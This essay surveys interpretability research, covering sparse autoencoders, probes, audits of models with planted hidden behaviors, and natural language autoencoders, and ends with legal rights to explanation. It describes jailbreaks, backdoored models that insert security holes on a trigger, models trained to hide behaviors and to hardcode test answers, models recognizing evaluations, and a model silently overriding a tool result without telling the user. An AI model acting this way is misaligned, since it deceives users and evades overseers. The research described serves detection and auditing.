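Goodfire's features helped researchers find problems in Dolci, but a simpler method might have found them too. Researchers can settle such questions by giving both methods the same task and comparing the results. Most published comparisons test sparse autoencoders, and the simpler method usually does better.

Some simpler methods also use the model's internals. A linear probe uses the same activations as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns one direction from labeled examples instead of many features from unlabeled text. Prompting requires no access to the internals.

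### Harmful requests in disguise

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose harmful-request detection as a practical task on which sparse autoencoders ought to do well. The requests included some disguised by jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's refusals. An ordinary probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers expected a classifier built from a few meaningful features to ignore those patterns and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

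They trained the classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B for about 4,000 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts contained one of four jailbreaks. Other prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as requests to count the words in a nasty piece of text. The researchers then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful. A harmful request was still labeled harmful even if the jailbreak worked and the model complied.

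They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

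Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstruction lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. They also suspect that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, and that the autoencoder may have features for accidental patterns as well as real ones.

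The result is a little less one-sided than it looks, because the autoencoder had already helped the researchers improve the data used for the probe. In an early version of the experiment, one of the autoencoder's best features for separating the two classes responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The researchers cleaned up such differences before comparing the methods.

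Even an excellent probe can raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, and one prompt in a thousand is harmful. The share of flagged prompts that are really harmful is

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.005) ≈ 17%

A developer could still use this probe as a first filter, since only about 0.6% of prompts would go on to a slower, more careful check.

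### Probing with poor data

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test with 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also made the tasks harder in ways developers often face, by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class much rarer than the other, flipping up to half the labels, or testing the probes on a different kind of text.

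Their method of comparison guards against lucky wins. A developer has five ordinary kinds of classifier, picks the one that scores best on validation data, and then measures it on separate test data. The researchers repeated this with sparse autoencoder probes added to the choices:

benefit = T(best of the ordinary methods and SAE probes) − T(best of the ordinary methods)

Here T is the test AUROC, and "best" means best on the validation data. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.90 in validation and an SAE probe scores 0.91, so the developer picks the SAE probe. If the ordinary probe then scores 0.90 on the test data and the SAE probe scores 0.88, the benefit is −0.02.

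With plenty of balanced data, the developer would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would have fallen slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, SAE probes did best in validation on up to 40 tasks but brought no benefit on average. Validation data can be misleading when labels are wrong or the text is unfamiliar, so for those cases the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary probe. They again found no overall advantage for the SAE probe.

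A sensible label can mislead. For example, the description of a feature for mentions of living rooms didn't include the fact that it worked mainly in English. The feature identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the text into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why an earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for autoencoders. In that study, the SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens too, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

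These results don't show that autoencoder features are meaningless. A linear probe can already find almost any direction that helps with a task, so even a perfect list of the model's own features might improve on the probe only slightly.

### Steering against prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for both detecting and steering towards concepts, using 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma models. They took the concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features, which should have favored the autoencoders. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to make it bring in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score was

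S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or zero if any of the three was zero. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the bridge therefore scores 0, and so does an answer that mentions nothing else. These are the averages across layers and models:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
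| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting steered the models best, by a wide margin in the larger one. The linear probe was among the best at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering, so a direction that reveals a concept may be of little use for controlling it. Counting words detected concepts nearly as well as reading activations did, which suggests that the detection task was fairly easy. Wu and colleagues note that word counts can exploit regularities in text written by a language model, and a language model wrote all the examples.

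The steering task also suited prompting, because models are good at bringing up a topic when asked. It is less clear that prompting would work best when a developer wants a change the model may not be able to make on request, such as no longer recognizing a test.

Wu and colleagues partly blame the autoencoders' poor scores on their feature labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) supports this explanation. When features were selected and relabeled with a supervised procedure, the autoencoders came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. The autoencoders evidently contained useful directions that the original labels hadn't identified. But LoRA scored well below prompting, and a developer who needs supervision to choose a feature loses much of the reason for using an autoencoder.

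### Looking for hidden behavior

In all these tests, the researchers knew what they were looking for, but autoencoders should be more useful when nobody does. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version subtly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using a stronger method for half of them.

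An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most setups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
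| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

With text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. None of these methods requires access to the model's internals. They helped only when a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent, which used the tools poorly by itself. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

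The five tools that used the model's internals gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker method of concealment, made almost no difference on the matching models trained on conversations, and lowered the rate by 3 or 4 points on models with the stronger concealment training. Steering towards honesty hurt performance most because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

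Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, with one notable exception. An agent using chat alone discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With an autoencoder, the agent saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and discovered the hostility in 8 runs. Using text completion with a helper, it succeeded in 15 runs.

Sometimes the agent was shown a useful clue and didn't follow it up. One model's hidden behavior was to write code that contained the expected answers to tests instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles. A person or a stronger agent might have done better, since Haiku 4.5 is far behind the best models of late 2026. The autoencoder tool also used activations from only 50 generic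 prompts. If a behavior appears only when a user claims to work at Anthropic, those prompts may never activate the relevant features.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, on a different automated audit, agents equipped with natural language autoencoders outperformed the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without its training data. The poor record of sparse autoencoders therefore may not extend to every tool that reads activations. Kantamneni helped lead both the work on natural language autoencoders and the negative study of SAE probes.

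### Known and unknown targets

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind's team proposes an explanation for many of these results. The team describes sparse autoencoders as powerful tools for discovering things researchers weren't looking for, such as a hidden goal or the planning of a rhyme. It thinks that once researchers know what they want to study, they do better to build a dataset for it and use a simpler method.

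There is good reason to expect this, because an autoencoder's training includes no information about which features a developer cares about. Labeled examples supply that information, so a probe can use any part of the activations that helps predict the label. But somebody has to know what to label, and nobody at DeepMind would have thought to train a probe for question marks.

A probe can detect a behavior very well even when safety training fails to remove it. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security holes if it gave 2024. Standard safety training left the behavior in place. In later work, linear probes detected whether the behavior had been triggered with an AUROC above 0.99. Detection this accurate would be enough to raise an alarm, though not to repair the model. The researchers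 had planted the behavior themselves, so they had all the labels they needed.

The evidence that autoencoders are especially good for discovery is weaker. AuditBench tested only discovery, and autoencoders added little. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoder features to find that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a period, and that many sentences in a standard grammar dataset were mislabeled. They then used ordinary probes to find both problems. To identify the period pattern, they ran a probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

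One practical advantage of autoencoders is that other people have already trained them and labeled their features for several open models. Developers can also use them to find several possible patterns at once, whereas a probe gives only one direction. On the grammar dataset, a single autoencoder feature did much better than the ordinary probe on the mislabeled sentences, although the two were about equally accurate overall.

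### Should researchers still aim for complete understanding?

In December 2025, DeepMind's team adopted "simplest method first" as its general approach to research. The team recommends starting from a goal that matters for safety, then choosing a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models and where they would accept success as progress towards that goal. It advises them to try prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning first, and to design new methods only when those fail. It advises researchers who prefer to follow their curiosity to do so for about two weeks at most, then look for a task that tests what they think they have learned.

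The team bases part of its argument on its disappointment with sparse autoencoders. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested, the most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

DeepMind's team also thinks complete understanding is far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away, and self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret. Many important behaviors now involve large models, long reasoning and tool use, which existing techniques handle badly. Because the team takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within two to five years, it especially values work that could be useful in that time.

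Gao argues for complete understanding because fixes that nobody understands can stop working without warning. That argument applies to the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, which doesn't show whether subtracting a direction removed all of the model's recognition of tests, or whether the same method will work on the next model. Somebody who knew how the model recognized tests could predict when the method would fail.

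Researchers can also game a proxy task without meaning to. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. In AuditBench, a team that tested only the models that were easier to audit would have badly overestimated its tools. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with weaker concealment, perhaps because a model trained on documents reveals a lot when it writes one. On conversation-trained models with stronger concealment, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

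A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs this way, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. DeepMind's team responds to this kind of objection by saying that long-term progress usually comes through shorter steps. The team adds that a proxy task can be about understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively.

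Gao's team can also measure its progress, by the size of the smallest circuit it finds that still performs a task. Smaller circuits may not lead to anything developers can use, since better reconstruction scores for autoencoders mostly didn't. But a method that becomes useful only when it is nearly complete would lose every early comparison with a baseline, so those comparisons can't rule out such a method.

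DeepMind's advice seems right to me for a developer who has to fix a fault this month, but it is a weaker guide to what the whole field should do. The team calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, so the disagreement is largely about how many researchers should work on it.

Anthropic's change of priorities in December 2026 brought its team closer to DeepMind's position, but one reason for the change complicates the advice to start with simple methods. Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the simplest methods, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

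This strengthens the case for looking inside models, but not necessarily for tracing circuits. A probe might detect an intention that a model never puts into words. But training a probe requires examples in which researchers know what the model intended, and those investigating Mythos 5 had none. Researchers can plant intentions, as in AuditBench, but these may be easier to find than intentions that arise on their own. Anthropic's team now works on monitoring for misalignment that models don't express and on finding the root causes of unwanted behavior, alongside more basic research.

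### Choosing a method

Barez and colleagues consider behavioral tests suitable for monitoring, for deciding what to investigate and for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old fault. Input attribution helps with debugging, and probes help with early detection. They reserve mechanistic analysis for cases where a developer has to verify how a model produces a behavior. A developer with an unexplained behavior, such as the Linux refusal, could therefore proceed as follows:

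1. **Reproduce the behavior and change one thing at a time.** Replace "kill" with "stop", remove the system's standing instructions and read any written reasoning. If a small change to the instructions fixes the problem on new prompts, and the model still refuses dangerous requests, there may be no need to go further.

2. **Decide what the explanation is for.** Measuring how often the model refuses takes only a good set of test questions. Catching refusals as they happen takes a detector, and editing the weights takes evidence about which components affect the refusal.

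3. **If there is a suspected cause, build a dataset for it.** Collect prompts that the model might mistake for threats, real threats and ordinary requests, then train a linear probe. Test it on kinds of prompt that it hasn't seen. Also try counting words and asking another language model to classify the prompts. If either works as well, the developer doesn't need the activations.

4. **If there is no suspected cause, search widely.** Have another model write many varied prompts and look for patterns in the answers. Sparse autoencoder features or natural language descriptions of activations may suggest more possibilities. Test each one as in step 3.

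5. **Intervene if the right repair depends on the cause.** A probe may show that the model represents the Linux question as violent, but not that this is why it refuses. Subtracting the direction can test that. Trace a circuit only if several explanations survive and they call for different repairs. Refusals are good candidates for tracing because the first token often settles the matter.

6. **Treat hidden intentions and missing capabilities separately.** Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but they can't show that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues say that developers need mechanistic analysis for such questions, but current methods miss too much to answer them alone. Until that changes, a developer who finds nothing should still limit what the model can access and keep monitoring what it does.

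## What can non-experts learn from mechanistic explanations?

Suppose a bank uses a language model to help decide on loans, and the model recommends rejecting an application. Several people with no training in machine learning have questions. The loan officer wants to know whether to follow the recommendation. The applicant wants to know what counted against them and how to challenge it. The bank's managers want to know what kinds of mistakes the model makes, and how often, because they decide whether to keep using it. A regulator wants to know whether the bank's account of the model is true. None of these people needs a list of neurons, although the regulator may need to hear from someone who has examined them.

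People also expect an explanation to take a certain form. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2019) reviews research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. Everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning they explain why one thing happened rather than another. An applicant who asks why the bank said no usually means "why no rather than yes?", or perhaps "why did my neighbor get a yes?" Everyday explanations are also selective. People pick one or two causes out of many and expect others to do the same. Researchers can build a contrast into their analysis by measuring the difference between the scores of two answers, such as "John" and "Matthew". But an attribution graph can have more than 200 nodes even after pruning, and choosing the one or two worth mentioning requires knowing something about the listener.

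Companies have mostly explained their models to their own engineers. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organizations and found that most explanation tools in use helped engineers debug models, while few reached the people the models affected. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) still describes the tools for examining a language model's internals as built for researchers.

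### Reading one graph

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem using a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. It had been told that the user couldn't see the tool's output, but it had also been told to report results accurately.

Their attribution graph for this answer has a simple shape. Features for "ends in 91" are active on the original problem, before the model calls the tool. A feature for "ends in 92" is active on the tool's output. Both contribute to the final answer, and the "91" features contribute more. A reader still needs to know quite a lot to understand this correctly:

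| In the graph | What it means | Easy misreading |
|---|---|---|
| A box labeled "ends in 91" | A feature that tends to be active around such numbers | The model thought those words |
| The box's position over the question | The feature was active before the tool ran | The model calculated the answer at the end |
| An arrow | An estimate of one feature's influence on this answer | A proven cause, or a general rule |
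| No box for something | Its influence was small, or the method missed it | It played no part |

A fair one-sentence summary would be "The model had already worked out the answer, and that affected its reply more than the tool's result did." This omits that the arrows are estimates and that the graph covers a single conversation, but most readers could accept those omissions. "The model ignored the tool" is shorter but wrong, because the tool's result had some influence. "The model lied about the tool" adds an intention that the graph doesn't show. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned deception, but only at the point where it gave the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone.

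The graph explains well why the model answered 491 rather than 492, but not why it didn't tell the user that the tool's result was different, which a manager at the bank would care about more. In this case the model was right and the tool was wrong, so a fair summary could even sound reassuring. But the same habit of overriding a tool without telling the user would be dangerous if the tool were looking up an applicant's income.

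### What happens when lay people look inside

PatchLens is designed to let people without technical training examine a model. It shows a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the word the model would be most likely to produce if it stopped at that layer, which is computed with a technique called the logit lens. A learner can enter an unfinished sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is and a matching one about the Colosseum, then drag a cell from the first grid onto the second. This performs activation patching without any code, and it may change the second answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

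Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an established tool that teaches how the parts of a language model fit together. They then gave participants 13 multiple-choice questions about how such models produce text. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers, and the Transformer Explainer group averaged 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The study can't show which tool taught more, but it makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely. One question depended on the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial never teaches, and leaving it out reduces the gap to 0.91 questions out of 12.

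The PatchLens group was also a little too confident. Its members rated their own understanding at 3.45 out of 5, against 3.30 in the other group, although they answered fewer questions correctly. When ratings and scores were converted to the same scale, their ratings were higher than their scores on six of nine topics, while the other group's were higher on only one. These comparisons are rough because most topics had only one question, but they suggest that seeing inside a model can make people overestimate how well they understand it.

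PatchLens was much better than Transformer Explainer at getting people to experiment. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 for Transformer Explainer. These PatchLens users mostly kept the form of an example and changed its content. One participant told the model that cats are made up of small mice, then asked what dogs are made up of. PatchLens users also found the work less mentally demanding. They complained about the controls, while the other group complained about jargon.

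*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested a display meant for ordinary use. Eighty people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot. For about half of them, the software compared the model's activations on those instructions with directions for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, and drew the results as a colored wheel. These participants rated the wheel's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. But they didn't revise their instructions more often than the other participants, end up with different chatbots or feel more able to predict unintended behavior.

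The group with the wheel did trust their chatbots more, at 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13 for the group without it. This result is weaker than it looks, because the group with the wheel already leaned towards higher trust before seeing it, and the change in trust during the session didn't differ significantly between the groups. Karny and colleagues also report ten comparisons of survey answers. If these were independent and the wheel had no effect, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one reaching the usual threshold for significance.

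Karny and colleagues argue that people need such displays because participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits, for instance expecting more honesty and less sycophancy than the wheel showed. But they compared people's expectations with the model's activations, not with the chatbot's later behavior. When they validated the display on artificial instructions, its scores followed the intended level of empathy closely but the level of hallucination only weakly, so a participant who disagreed with the wheel about truthfulness might have been right.

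### Do explanations make people trust too much?

Studies of other kinds of explanation give more reason to worry. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested models that identify human-readable concepts and then base their answers on them. Experts who couldn't correct the concepts agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time. Experts who could correct them started out more skeptical and ended up more accurate. Among lay people, correcting the concepts increased agreement with the model in every group but improved accuracy only for those working with a poor model.

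Agreement is an imperfect measure of trust, because people also need to agree in the right cases. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy, and a person agrees with it 70% of the time but at random. The person is right when they accept a correct answer or reject a wrong one:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

That is worse than always accepting the model's answer, even though the amount of trust looks perfect.

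*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was competent, without judging what the explanation said. It also describes a study of brain imaging in which GPT-4's detailed, fluent reasons led people to defer to wrong recommendations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes a similar tendency to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their logic. As one remedy, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* suggests making people ask why a recommendation might be wrong before they can accept it. A bank could fairly easily require this of its loan officers.

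There is little evidence on how lay people read mechanistic explanations. The two studies above involved 141 people for an hour or less, and neither asked them to predict how a model would respond to a new prompt or to find the cause of a fault. Most of the other evidence is about input attributions. Lincroft and colleagues report that people regularly misread these, treating highlighted words or regions as causes when the model didn't rely on them.

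Researchers have given the prediction test to AI agents but not to people. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behavior from real conversations and looked for changes to the prompt that would prevent it. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When the inputs were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The names "max" and "min" had caused the mistake. People who have never programmed could understand this contrastive explanation, which has only one cause, and finding it did not require looking inside the model.

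They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular changes to a prompt would alter a model's behavior. Opus predicted no better with sparse autoencoder labels, or with either of two other tools that put activations into words, than it did from the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned the changed part of the prompt and the behavior. But when the changed part did cause the behavior, the descriptions from one tool, the natural language autoencoder, stated this only 0.6% of the time. A person might use the same tools better than Opus did, but would still be reading text that describes what is in an activation and seldom what it causes.

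### Putting activations into words

Those tools produce the mechanistic explanations that a lay person is most likely to meet. The oldest kind of explanation is the feature label written by a language model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labeling as the slowest and least reliable stage of the process. For example, a reader wouldn't suspect from the "living room" label in the previous section that the feature didn't respond to the same phrase in French.

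An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train one by putting placeholder tokens in a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" and adding an activation v from the other model at those positions:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, early in its processing. The formula scales the added activation to the same length as h, so the oracle can handle activations of any size. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it judges whether a text is positive or a statement is true. In others, it answers questions about instructions given to the other model, or predicts the words just before or after a passage.

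The oracles were tested on models trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a word such as "moon" without ever saying it. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On a task with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle improved on earlier methods, but it still missed the secret word about four times in five, so people can't rely on it to show that a model has no secrets.

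Correct answers are also hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that simply rewording a question raised or lowered their own oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. A worried customer may ask a leading question, such as "Is the model biased against me?", which suggests an answer to the oracle.

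A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. If V is the verbalizer, which describes an activation h, and R is the reconstructor, which rebuilds it from the description, training reduces the average error

L = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer initially produces nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train it on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a text. At that stage, the reconstructions account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%. The descriptions keep the style of Claude's summaries throughout, so their readable prose comes partly from how the training began and shouldn't count as evidence that the model's internal state resembles prose.

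Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translating the descriptions into French or paraphrasing them hardly affected the reconstruction, so the two models don't seem to be using a secret code. They also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into steering directions. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had instructions that rewarded even numbers, and it usually gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and steering with the resulting direction, made it give odd numbers much more often. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so this is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

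### How the translations invent things

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked NLA descriptions against the text the model had been reading. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. One text gave the real name of a singer who performs as Jonn Hart. The description correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but it gave three different wrong names.

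The same descriptions were informative enough that another language model, reading only a description, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Descriptions can be informative and still contain false details because training rewards any words that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. For a passage about Korean history, naming a particular royal chronicle that the passage never mentions may still help the reconstructor rebuild the activation.

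But a claim without support in the text isn't always an error. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to users who wrote in English. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. A check against the text would have marked this as unsupported, but it was a useful clue. The researchers later found training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English and left the answer in the original language.

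Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, attributes the problem to a mismatch between training and use. Training does not require a description to rule anything out, but a person who relies on one needs to tell a true account from a similar false one. Denamganaï used an NLA's own reconstructor to choose between descriptions. It chose the right description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it chose correctly only 60.2% of the time (35 cases, standard error 6.7%), which is hard to distinguish from guessing. People would probably find the task harder because, unlike the reconstructor, they cannot compare each description with the real activation.

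In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made the descriptions considerably more accurate by adding a short final stage of training that rewards claims the text confirms and penalizes claims it contradicts. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The reward also covers only claims that somebody can check against the text. Regulators would most want to rely on claims about what a model intends, and the reward can't directly correct those claims when they are false.

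People who regularly use NLAs have learned to read them for general themes, give more weight to claims that recur at several positions, and check findings with other methods. Someone who sees a single description in a news story is more likely to remember its most vivid phrase.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for the public, warns that the most important limitation of NLA descriptions is that they can be wrong. It also reports that, according to NLAs, Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a popular coding test, but it doesn't explain how this was measured. The researchers sampled 50 positions from each answer and counted the answer if the description at any of them suggested that the model recognized a test. If such descriptions occurred independently, about 0.6% of positions would be enough to produce 26%, and sampling 200 positions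 would raise the figure to about 70%. The comparison with ordinary conversations, where the figure was less than 1%, is still informative. But a lay reader could easily take these percentages as the strength of the model's belief, which the technical paper warns against.

### Asking the model to explain itself

A conversation might suit lay people better than any fixed description, because they can say what they don't understand. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that models should act as teachers. The model would work out what a person already knows about it, offer explanations without waiting for the right question, and adjust them as the conversation went on. The aim is for the person to understand the model better. The model could then write a summary for others to check.

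The proposal is appealing for the loan applicant, who could ask follow-up questions about their own case. But a model can explain itself fluently and still be wrong, as Claude was when it described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach depends on a cooperative model and is less suited to high-stakes safety work. They suggest questioning a model while researchers change its internals, as surgeons talk to patients during brain operations. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with changes it didn't choose. They propose this for future research and haven't tested it.

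They also admit that such conversations are hard to evaluate, because each person's replies shape the explanation they get. User satisfaction is poor evidence that an explanation is good, since a model that adapts to its listener may learn to be convincing without being accurate. A better test would be whether talking to the model helps people predict its behavior or find faults faster.

A model's claim about what would have changed its answer is easy to check. If it says that it would have recommended a loan had the applicant's income been higher, anyone with access to the system can change the income and run it again. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior, and the models improved even on kinds of conversation not included in the training. Training them to give open-ended reasons had mixed results. Applicants may therefore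 learn more by asking "What would have changed your answer?" than by asking "Why?", provided that somebody tests the model's reply.

### The legal right to an explanation

European law has been moving towards this sort of answer. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer a poor risk. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Court had to decide what that phrase means.

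It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a description of every step isn't enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far changes to their personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

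An attribution graph would fail the intelligibility test, while the Court's suggestion about different data resembles the contrastive explanations that people prefer. The word "actually" matters for language models because if a bank asked its model for a reason and passed the reply on to the applicant, the explanation would be intelligible but might have nothing to do with how the model reached its recommendation. The bank could check the explanation by changing one detail of the application at a time and running the model repeatedly. Evidence from the model's internals would be most useful where these tests leave doubt, for example about whether the model treats a postcode as a sign of ethnicity or of local house prices.

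The GDPR right applies to decisions made solely by automated means, so a bank might avoid it if its loan officer weighs the model's advice. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. It gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if the decision seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The organization that used the system must provide the explanation, so the duty here falls on the bank, not the model's developer. A bank that rents a model from another company may not have enough access to examine the internals.

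The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date for Article 86 to take effect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal would also postpone the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, but it would not change the date for Article 86. If the classification rules take effect after Article 86 does, applicants who invoke the article in the meantime may first have to argue about whether it covers the bank's system.

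### Can the public trust findings it can't check?

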